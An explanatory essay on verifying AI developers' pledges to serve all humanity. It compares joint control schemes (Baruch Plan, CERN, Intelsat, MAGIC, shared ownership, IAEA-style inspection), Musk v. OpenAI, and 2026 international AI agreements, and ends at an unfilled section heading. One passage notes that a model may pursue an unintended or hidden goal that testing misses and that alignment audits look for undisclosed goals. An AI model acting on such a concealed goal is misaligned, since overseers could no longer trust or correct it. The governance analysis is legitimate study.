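# Joint control of advanced AI as a substitute for trusting one developer's pledge

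## What a pledge to serve all of humanity claims, and why it is hard to check

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most intellectual work. Some of them have promised that it will serve all of humanity, not only their owners, customers or home country. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has described its purpose in roughly those words since its founding in 2015. Outsiders have few ways to check such a pledge. One proposed remedy is joint control, in which several independent parties share power over the AI so that nobody has to rely on one developer's word.

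An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a comparatively short program uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model and alter it. The developer sets the weights through training, in which computers repeatedly run the model on huge quantities of text and other data, measure how far each output falls from the desired one, and adjust the weights slightly to narrow the gap. Later stages of training reward the kinds of answers and actions the developer wants. Engineers do not write a model's goals in code, and they cannot simply read them from the finished weights.

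A model specification is a document in which a developer states how its model should behave and whom it should serve. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, calls its version a constitution. Developers use these documents in the later stages of training, for instance when they write sample answers or grade the model's answers. But a developer can change either the published document or the model's weights without changing the other.

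### Why a promise to everyone might calm a race

The argument that an AI's aim affects how hard people will fight over it is more than twenty years old. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligent AI should start from a procedure instead of a list of moral rules. It would work out what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. In his simplest illustration, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense he wants box B. This is a very ambitious version of a humanity-wide target, meaning a goal or set of values that counts the interests or wishes of every person.

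One reason Yudkowsky gave for having an AI serve all of humanity was to "avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic", meaning the procedure the AI starts from. He imagined a man named Dennis who thinks it fair that he should own the world, and a programmer who takes advice on whether to listen to him. Each adviser might prefer to be put in charge himself, but the programmer deletes the adviser's own name from any advice before reading it. The remaining advice has to be a general policy, and a policy of obeying whoever claims the world appeals only to the claimant.

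He then tried the idea on the least promising people he could think of, an imagined group of al-Qaeda programmers who are technically brilliant but afraid of making a mistake. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. The American would ignore "Study the Qur'an." He might accept only advice that he would also want them to follow, which is to distrust their present selves and include the whole world in the calculation. The two sides want opposite futures but arrive at the same instruction, each expecting that wiser people would agree with it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, took up the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he also urged developers to adopt early the principle that superintelligence should exist for the benefit of all.

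Yudkowsky was less sure of the conclusion than this summary suggests. Leaving aside projects run by people like Dennis and those too careless to doubt themselves, he did not know whether the rest would still have something to fight over. He also granted that the programmers choose the starting point, and that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final results. Even altruists would therefore still have some reason to want to get there first.

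Whether a rival has reason to race against a developer who has made the pledge depends partly on how likely the rival thinks the pledge is to be kept. Suppose the rival believes the pledge with probability *p*. It values an AI that serves it alone at 1, one that serves everyone at *s*, and one that serves only the other developer at 0. If it races, it gives up *c* and has a chance *q* of finishing first. Its expected value is *ps* if it holds back and *q* + (1 − *q*)*ps* − *c* if it races, so it does better by racing whenever *q*(1 − *ps*) is greater than *c*.

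Put in some invented numbers: an even chance of winning, a cost of 0.1, and a rival who values an AI for everyone at 0.9. If the rival fully believes the pledge, the left-hand side is 0.05 and it stays out. At 50% belief the figure is 0.275 and it races. The break-even point is about 89%. At zero belief the pledge drops out of the formula altogether, and the rival behaves exactly as if nobody had promised anything. A second condition is easy to miss. The rival must also think an AI for everyone nearly as good as one of its own; with *s* at 0.5 it races even against a developer it trusts completely. (The sum leaves out the danger that haste produces an AI nobody controls, which would give every party a further reason to slow down.)

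So the strategic argument requires a high degree of belief, which readers of the thought experiment have only because they are told which programmers are like Dennis. Real competitors lack that information, and a sensible real-life Dennis would publish the same pledge as everyone else.

### The four claims inside the pledge

A developer that says its AI will serve all of humanity is making four claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

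| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The written target covers everyone | The complete model specification, including how it settles conflicts between people, and assurance that no unpublished instructions override it |
| Training used that target | A training record (the logged data, code, settings and intermediate versions of the model) that leads to these weights and no others |
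| The trained model pursues it | Tests of the model's behaviour, and study of its internal workings, by examiners with enough access to catch a hidden goal |
| No one can later change it alone | Proof of who holds copies of the weights, whose consent an alteration needs, and that no spare copy lies outside the arrangement |

The written target is the easiest of these to inspect, because a developer can publish it. But a phrase such as "benefits all of humanity" does not specify how to weigh people's preferences. It could mean one person, one vote, or it could mean a rule like Yudkowsky's, under which a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Both rules count every person, but they could produce very different outcomes. The phrase also does not specify what the model should do when a paying customer wants something that harms a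 stranger.

An outsider typically has only the published specification and the finished product, and cannot tell from them whether the developer used that specification in training. The developer could have trained on a different one, or trained on the published one and then added a further round of training that favours its owners. The logs that would expose this are on the developer's own machines.

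Even developers who honestly train an AI to serve humanity can give it a goal they didn't intend. Yudkowsky's example was an AI trained to make humans smile, which might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The designers wanted happiness, but the training signal measured something else. Tests can reveal such a gap when the test situations resemble the ones that matter, but a model that acts well in every tested situation may still act badly in an untested one. Examiners therefore also try alignment audits, which look for the goals a model acts on, including undisclosed ones.

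The fourth claim is about the future, so examining today's model cannot establish it. A model that serves everyone now could serve one company by next month if somebody with the weights retrains it, and retraining costs far less than building the model did. An outsider would need evidence about how the weights are secured and who can access them. This includes evidence that no other copy of the file exists, which is very hard to prove.

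The pledge holds only if all four claims do, so strong evidence for one claim cannot make up for having none for another. A rival who is 95% confident of each claim, and treats them as independent, is about 81% confident of the whole pledge. In the invented example above, that would not have been enough to keep the rival out of the race. The claims are probably not independent, since a developer who lies about one is more likely to lie about another. If so, the chance that all four hold is somewhat above 81%, though it cannot exceed 95%.

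### Sincere, enforceable, verifiable

Arguments about pledges often fail to distinguish three properties. A pledge is sincere if the people who make it mean it, enforceable if somebody has the standing and power to hold them to it, and verifiable if outsiders can find out whether they are keeping it.

Public debate tends to focus on sincerity, which is the least useful of the three for this purpose. Sincere people can fail, and Yudkowsky wrote that without a technical solution, a well-meaning designer's intentions "will be irrelevant to the outcome". Sincere people can also change their minds, or lose their jobs to people who never made the promise. Enforceability is not much use without verification either, because a contract gives little protection against a breach the other side cannot detect.

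OpenAI's founding commitment to openness is a good example of the reverse case, a commitment that anyone can check but nobody can enforce. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, describe two founding commitments: to develop AGI safely for the benefit of all humanity, and to develop it openly, so that others could freely use the models, code and research. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 model only in stages. In 2020 it offered the successor, GPT-3, only through a paid service and kept the inner workings secret. Anyone interested could see that the practice had changed, but this gave them no way to reverse it.

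The commitment to benefit everyone is much harder to observe. OpenAI's mission, as Murray and Andhov quote it, is "to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". In its Charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, the company promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, to avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, and to treat its duty to humanity as primary. It also promised that if another project with compatible values and a concern for safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

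That last promise comes close to putting the race argument into practice, and it has the same weak point, because OpenAI itself would judge whether the other project's values were compatible and whether success was near. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. It also mostly does not address the four claims. It states how a company will conduct itself, but it does not specify what a model should aim at, describe a training record that others could examine, or place the weights beyond the company's sole control.

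OpenAI's founders did not find one another's good intentions sufficient. At the trial described below, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that they had not wanted AGI "under the control of any one person, no matter how good their intents are", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In early 2018 his co-founder Elon Musk proposed to take charge of OpenAI, either by owning most of a profit-making arm or by having his car company, Tesla, absorb the whole organisation. The others refused, as International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) recounts. Musk left the board that year and, whatever his motives, OpenAI's mission did not deter him from starting a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

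### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk also took OpenAI to court, and his case is the closest thing so far to a legal test of a pledge to humanity. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, though his lawyer had earlier put the figure at about $45 million (Fortune, 2025). He filed in California state court in February 2024 and in federal court in Oakland later that year.

Three of Musk's claims reached trial. He alleged breach of charitable trust, arguing that his donations had bound OpenAI to a charitable purpose and that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed it by turning the organisation towards profit. He also alleged that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves in the process, and that Microsoft, a major investor, had aided and abetted the breach. Fortune (2026) reported before the trial that he wanted as much as $134 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable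 arm, a return to nonprofit status, and the removal of both executives. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit for ever. The Decoder (2026) noted that its lawyers also argued that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations.

The court found the claims strong enough to go to trial. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block OpenAI's conversion during the case but offered a faster trial on the core claims. In January 2026 she refused to dismiss them, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). The trial opened on 27 April and lasted three weeks. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports eleven days of live testimony from more than twenty witnesses.

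The nine jurors had only an advisory role, because claims of this type are for a judge to decide. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, they found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. International Business Times reported a different cut-off date for each claim: August 2021 for the first, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal commentary that cites the court docket, explains that the verdict form asked about timing first, and jurors who found a claim out of time could skip the remaining questions. They therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a trust or enriched anyone. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding at once, dismissed the claims as untimely, and adopted the verdict in a written order two days later. The claim against Microsoft was dismissed with the others.

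Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A party normally can't appeal until the whole case ends, and the parts of the lawsuit on competition law were still pending, so on 19 May his lawyers asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims already decided. When Mondaq reviewed the docket, some time after 10 August, she had not done so and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), published on 26 November, still reported only that he had said he would appeal. (xAI did take OpenAI to the Ninth Circuit during the summer, but in a separate case over alleged theft of trade secrets.) An appeal may be hard to win, because when Musk ran out of time to sue is a question of fact. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*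 (Goldman, 2026) reported that the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer.

The ruling established that Musk could not enforce these claims because he brought them too late. It left open whether OpenAI kept its promise. It also left open whether the founders' dealings with Musk created a charitable trust, which according to Goldman the court would have had to decide before considering a breach. A donor who sued in time might win or lose on the same facts.

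Murray and Andhov, both law professors, see the case as a sign of how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Musk was in an unusual position because he was a founder who had given tens of millions of dollars. Nearly all of the people the mission is meant to benefit gave nothing and could not have brought his claim. In American law, the state attorney general usually guards a charity's purpose and may let a private person, known as a relator, sue on the public's behalf. California's attorney general denied Musk that status, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), a notice the company filed with the court. Public enforcement did take place through talks in 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring.

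Time limits on lawsuits are a poor fit for a pledge to benefit humanity, because the benefit lies years ahead, at an unknown date. A donor who sues at the first change of structure can show little harm, and one who waits to see the results may find, as Musk did, that the deadline to sue has passed. Courts have good reasons for these limits, since memories fade and defendants need to be able to plan. But the limits suit a broken contract for goods better than a slow drift away from a mission.

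The trial gave outsiders some evidence about sincerity, because it put private papers and sworn testimony on the public record. According to Local News Matters, Brockman testified that the mission came first for him, but his journal contained notes on the best way to make a billion dollars. James Rubinowitz, a New York lawyer who teaches a course on AI in litigation, told the outlet that OpenAI won but left "the worst documentary evidence about its governance" in public view. That evidence emerged more than ten years after OpenAI's founding, and only because a very rich man paid for the lawsuit.

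A victory for Musk would have done little to help outsiders check OpenAI's pledge. The remedies he sought concerned money, legal form and two executives. The three claims at trial did not depend on which specification OpenAI had used in training or what its models had learned to pursue, and a rival company or a foreign government would have learned nothing new about either, whichever side won. A court can order a company to become a nonprofit again, but the nonprofit would still hold the model weights, and the public would still have to trust its account of what the models had learned.

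Proposals for joint control respond to that difficulty by bringing in other governments, outside directors, or independent holders of keys to the weights. Each of these parties could in principle see or block something that outsiders now cannot, but each might also be mistaken, captured or dishonest. For each of the four claims, we therefore have to ask whether sharing control would produce evidence that a sceptical outsider could check, or would only give that outsider more people to trust.

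## Choosing what states will share: research, ownership or inspection

Governments that want joint control of advanced AI must decide what to share. They can pay for research together and share the results, or they can jointly own the laboratory, its computers and the finished model. They can also leave all of that with a company or a single country and share only the right to inspect it. Governments have tried or negotiated versions of each for nuclear technology, particle physics and satellites, and most proposals for AI borrow from one of those cases.

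### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand the dangerous parts of nuclear work to an international body. The idea came from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely shaped and the State Department published that March. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage the world's uranium mines and the plants that enrich uranium or make plutonium. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research with radioactive isotopes, under licence.

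The Acheson-Lilienthal Report concluded that inspection alone would not be enough. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so if every country may run one, inspectors have to watch all of them and judge what each owner intends. If only an international authority may run them, inspectors don't have to judge intentions, because any nationally owned plant is a violation. The report also proposed spreading the authority's plants across many countries, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would not gain a decisive lead.

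Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate, took an amended version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in June. He added punishments for violators and a rule that permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working, and it expected to put that system in place in stages.

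Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, and work out controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. The Soviet Union was in the minority in nearly every UN body, so without a veto it could expect to lose any dispute over whether it had cheated. Baruch's timetable would also have required it to open its territory and reveal its uranium deposits while the Americans still had bombs. But the Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, and under Gromyko's plan the Americans would have destroyed theirs before anyone could check for such a program.

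At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb. Better terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin had made the bomb an urgent priority in 1945, and many officials in Washington doubted that he would accept any inspection at all.

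Both obstacles would probably return in negotiations over AI. A state whose companies lead the field would want proof that its rivals had stopped before it shared a model with them, and the rivals would want access to the model before they stopped. Each state would also ask who could outvote it if it were accused of cheating.

### CERN

The founders of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, largely avoided these problems by choosing a subject with little immediate military or commercial value. Its convention, which twelve states signed in 1953, bars the laboratory from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. A Council of member states governs it. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income but have one vote each, so Germany, which contributes about a fifth of the budget, has the same vote as Greece. The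 Council decides many questions by simple majority, but it needs a two-thirds majority to appoint a director-general and unanimity to admit a new member.

Outsiders can check CERN's work unusually well. When it announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, two separate teams had found the particle with separately built detectors. Both published their analyses, so a physicist in a country outside CERN did not have to trust the Council.

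An AI laboratory that published everything would offer similar evidence for three of the four claims in a pledge, because anyone could read the model specification, go through the training record and test the model. But publishing the weights would undermine the fourth claim, that no one can later change the model alone, because anyone could download and retrain them. A laboratory that keeps its weights secret for this reason gives up much of the openness that makes CERN easy to check.

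Countries would also find it harder to agree on equal votes than they did at CERN. A CERN member that loses a vote on the next accelerator loses some money and perhaps some prestige, but a country that lost a vote on what an AGI should aim at might lose much more. Large countries would be reluctant to take that risk on the same terms as small ones.

### Intelsat

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat) is in some ways a closer match for AI, because communications satellites had both commercial and strategic value. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar, describes how it worked.

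The United States led in communications satellites in the early 1960s and could have built a global system alone. It invited partners mostly for political reasons. It wanted a quick victory in the space race and to reach developing countries before communism did. It also expected that without a public initiative the telephone company AT&T would build a monopoly serving only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other nations on the system. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that founded Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager. Members contributed capital and paid to use the satellites. In exchange, they received a return on their investment and free access to the project's inventions and technical data.

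Votes depended on use, which the members at first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. Its share would fall as new members joined, but they could take no more than 17% in total. The American share could never drop below 50.5%, so nothing could pass if the United States opposed it.

For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. If the members were deadlocked after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. The three non-European countries could meet that threshold without Europe, so Europe alone could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. Forethought reports that, in practice, the members made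 most decisions unanimously.

Washington got these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. Talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in 1973. The agreements capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. A new assembly gave each country one vote. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after losing business to fibre-optic cables and rival satellites.

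The Soviet Union had no share in the Intelsat bargain, and in 1971 it founded a small competitor called Intersputnik. Intelsat divided power among allies partly to help them compete with the Soviet Union, so it gave the Soviets no reassurance. An AI project organized the same way might convince Japan or Germany that the result would serve them, but China would see its main rival gain money, engineers and chip suppliers, and would be no better able to inspect the model than before.

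A planned decline in the leader's votes is also harder to rely on with AI. Europeans who disliked the 1964 terms could safely wait, because a few more years of American-run satellites would do them no irreversible harm. A state that controlled an AGI during the interim period might be powerful enough by the end of it to ignore its promise to renegotiate.

### Joint laboratories for AI

The Multinational Artificial General Intelligence Consortium (MAGIC), proposed in 2023, closely resembles the Atomic Development Authority. Its member states would jointly support one highly secure organisation, the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. They would enforce a moratorium on all other advanced AI development, leave narrow AI systems alone, and share the benefits equitably among themselves. The argument about uranium plants also applies here. If only MAGIC may train very large models,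 any other very large training run is a violation, and inspectors need not ask what the model is for. The proposal does not address whether states would accept such a moratorium or which laws would enforce it.

Secrecy would protect MAGIC's weights from thieves, but it would also shut out most of the people who might want to check them. An ordinary citizen of a member state would have to take the consortium's word about the model's goals, much as she now takes a company's. She might still be better off in one respect, because governments that distrust each other would find it hard to keep a common secret from the rest of the world if each had its own engineers on site with access to the training record. A consortium of close allies would offer much less of this protection than one that included both the United States and China.

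A single laboratory could also be captured. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, argued in 2023 for a network of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories in several countries that would work on safe AI and on defences against dangerous AI. If one laboratory made a serious mistake or fell under the control of an ambitious government, the others could notice and respond. They could also test one another's results, as the two Higgs teams did. However, keeping powerful models in several laboratories would give thieves more places to break into. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Canada has since committed $150 million to Bengio's own work on safer AI, though this is a national grant to one effort rather than an international network.

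MacAskill and Hadshar start from the view that any feasible international project has to appeal to the United States. They think weighted votes could leave the US in primary control while giving allies real influence. Allies have more to bargain with than they did in 1964. The most advanced chips, for example, depend on factories in Taiwan and on machines from the Dutch company ASML. MacAskill and Hadshar do not argue that a multilateral AGI project is the right approach, or that Intelsat is clearly a better guide than CERN or the Manhattan Project.

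Intelsat's history offers little help with the choice of a target. Its members voted on budgets, contracts and launches. A communications satellite relays whatever its users send, so nobody had to agree on what it should try to achieve. In an AI project, somebody would have to decide which kind of vote applies to the model specification. If the members treated it as a routine matter under the interim rules, the United States could write it alone. If they treated it as an important one, the United States would need a few allies. (MacAskill published a separate voting plan in 2026.)

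Countries that lack a leading developer could also work together without the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford paper co-written by Bengio, estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They think middle powers must otherwise either depend on foreign models or fall behind without them, and one risk they see in dependence is that the foreign developer decides which values go into the model. They propose pooling computers, specialised data and researchers, and point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

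Abecassis and colleagues may be right that such a partnership would make its members less dependent. Its effect on the race is less clear. Washington and Beijing would see it as another competitor promising good intentions, unless the partners also gave outsiders a way to check the model.

### Shares open to the whole world

Bostrom had earlier urged developers to commit themselves to the common good. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes leaving development with one or more companies and letting people and governments everywhere buy their shares. Each company's home country would regulate it and promise not to nationalise it, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom says he does not have very high confidence in the model, and he calls the present situation an imperfect version of it.

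He has three main reasons for preferring it to a new international body. Property law has a long record, while a treaty organisation might take years to negotiate. Rich and powerful shareholders would have a personal reason to resist a government that tried to seize the company. And rival countries could buy a stake instead of building a competitor. He suggests a possible limit of about 20% on any one country's stake. He also doubts that an organisation with staff from nearly 200 countries could keep its secrets.

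Bostrom also claims that the open investment plan is fairer than a national project. He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared a national project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. By this measure, open investment is slightly less unequal than an American state project, though people too poor to own shares would have no direct stake in either.

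Owning shares does not necessarily bring control. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, with an illustrative 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and the last might go to founders or other key parties. Suppose a company issued 900 million shares of the first class, 99 million of the second and 1 million of the third. The third class would make up 0.1% of the shares but carry about 35% of the votes, more than the first class, which would make up 90% of the shares and carry about 31%. Bostrom would ideally like voting rights to be widely spread, but worldwide investment does not guarantee that.

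The race calculation in the previous section gives a rough idea of how much an ownership stake might reduce a rival's incentive to race. In that calculation, a rival that held back got nothing if the other developer broke its pledge. If the rival owned 20% of that developer, it might get something like 0.2 instead. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the rival would need to be about 86% confident in the pledge to stay out of the race, down from about 89%. This small gain disappears if the rival expects the host state to confiscate its shares.

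Bostrom anticipates that fear and suggests placing many of the company's data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its word. Like the 1946 idea of spreading nuclear plants around the world, this would give other countries a way to retaliate but wouldn't help them find out the model's goals.

Shareholders get audited accounts and a vote on directors. They don't normally see training records, and a company would have good commercial reasons to withhold them. Bostrom notes that if the company were a public benefit corporation, a legal form that commits it to a social purpose, foreign governments could sue it for neglecting that purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders above a minimum holding can bring such a case, so a government would have to buy enough stock to qualify, and it would still need evidence of a breach.

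The table compares these plans with international inspection of work that remains under private or national control. Whoever runs a project would normally write its model specification and so decide how the model should behave.

| Proposal | Who owns the model | Who sets its target | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | A consortium of states | The consortium | Little directly; member states could check through their own staff |
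| Intelsat for AGI | Member states and other investors | Members by weighted vote, with the United States strongest | Members could see technical data; non-members would see little more than now |
| Bengio's network | Public, non-profit laboratories | The laboratories, under rules their backers agree | Whether one laboratory can reproduce another's results |
| Middle-power partnership | The partner countries | The partners | Whatever access the partners decide to give |
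| Bostrom's shareholding | One or more companies | Directors and managers, within the host state's law | Accounts and share votes, but not training |
| Inspection | The existing developer | The existing developer | Whatever the inspection agreement covers |

### The case for inspection

After the Baruch Plan failed, most countries eventually settled for inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, owns no reactors or mines of any importance. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agree to declare their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors compare a plant's accounts with their own measurements and leave seals and cameras between visits. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, and plans its checks to notice a loss of that size in time for other countries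 to react.

The system has caught some violations and missed others. In 1992 the agency's samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Detection did not stop the programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors throughout the 1980s, partly because they visited only the sites it had declared. The agency learned the programme's size after the 1991 Gulf War, and many countries later agreed to give it wider access. The agency can report a violation to the Security Council, but a permanent member can still veto the response, which is the problem Baruch raised.

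For AI, inspection has a practical advantage over joint ownership. The United States and China could each admit inspectors without merging their laboratories, sharing profits or showing each other how to build better models. Companies would keep their property, and governments could start by inspecting a few large developers while they negotiated the rest.

Scientists have proposed several versions. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. Its signatories want developers to show their own governments that their systems will not cross agreed red lines, and they want early-warning thresholds for models that come close. Other states would then have to trust the developer's government unless they could check its work. A separate appeal for global red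 lines goes further. Its supporters want a list of prohibitions, verification that others can audit, and an independent body to oversee the agreement, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*. They left the details to governments.

Supporters of joint control reply that inspection still lets the developer choose the model's goals. The IAEA checks that a country has not diverted uranium to weapons, but does not decide who gets the electricity from its reactors. Inspectors who enforced red lines for AI could confirm that a model won't help make a biological weapon without learning whose interests it puts first.

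This reply is correct about most current proposals, but inspection could in principle cover more. If a developer published a humanity-wide target, an agreement could entitle inspectors to check that training had used it and to examine what the model had learned. A foreign government might find the inspectors' results more convincing than a joint owner's assurances, because inspectors have less to lose by reporting a fault than people who built the model and share in its profits.

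Inspection would still not stop a developer from changing the model afterwards. Inspectors could report the change, but to prevent it, someone outside the company would need a veto over changes to the model, which would make the arrangement a form of joint custody.

### What governments agreed in 2026

Governments met unusually often in 2026 to discuss AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a G7 summit in Évian, France, where leaders met the heads of AI companies, and a UN dialogue in Geneva open to all 193 member states. Three agreements or statements followed in the autumn.

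On 22 September the Dutch government published a joint call for tighter control of frontier AI, the most capable models. The signatories wanted mandatory tests before release, including assessment by outside experts, and common standards for reporting serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new international institution that would set standards, help verify compliance, and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists 21 countries and the European Commission as signatories, while Karadeglija counts 20 countries. Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not. The same day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI.

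The proposed institution would be closer to the IAEA than to MAGIC, and it would not own laboratories or models. So far, the signatories only want other governments to explore the idea.

France then brought governments and companies together in Paris on 9 November. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) details the resulting declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Developers promised to disclose the known capabilities, limits and risks of their models, open them to qualified independent experts, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on liability for large-scale harm. Both agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a common public repository.

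BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists as signatories six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Global News also lists Japan. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the American treasury secretary attended the meeting.

The declaration is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to its contents but that it would not work without regulators to follow up. Even if every signatory complied, the evaluations would focus on malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on loss of control. A repository of these results would be useful to outsiders, but they could not learn from it whether a developer had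 trained its model to serve everyone.

After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in September, the United States and China announced a narrower arrangement of regular talks, which the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The first round was due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also planned a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to cover technological cooperation or comprehensive governance. One of them, Paul Triolo, said each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*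 (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep a human involved in every major military decision that uses AI, and that this would not affect the competition between the two countries. The US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips days earlier. No written statement from the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so other countries have only Bessent's description of it.

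The September call and the Paris declaration deal with tests, standards and information, while the American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk and to exchange warnings. None of these agreements gives states shared ownership of a model or shared custody of its weights.

European politicians and researchers have spoken for years of a "CERN for AI", which would involve shared ownership. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the comparison in 2025 to promote large public-private computing centres for European companies and scientists. Such plans aim mainly to help Europe compete. They share equipment and costs, while proposals such as MAGIC share authority over a technology that their supporters think too dangerous for any one country or company to control.

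On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched a laboratory called the European Future AI Initiative. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027, and one of its aims is to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the laboratory will be a non-profit company whose shareholder is a consortium of states, which other European countries may join. The laboratory itself will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide up the computing time.

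The founders say the first phase will have more than €1 billion in resources. This includes €800 million from private partners over five years, some of it as computing time and engineering help rather than cash. The seven governments are also considering contributing 100 million processor-hours a year, equal to about 11,400 processors running continuously. The largest private data centres have hundreds of thousands of processors. The first programmes may include models that predict how physical scenes change, and tools for scientific research.

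The consortium will therefore give several states a common stake in a laboratory, but they have not agreed on what that stake means for its models. Libnanews notes that the launch announcement did not settle how the laboratory will license its models or their weights. If it releases the weights openly, any member, company or foreign government can retrain them. If it keeps them private, the members will still have to decide who holds the copies and who can approve changes.

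## Putting an outside board over an existing developer

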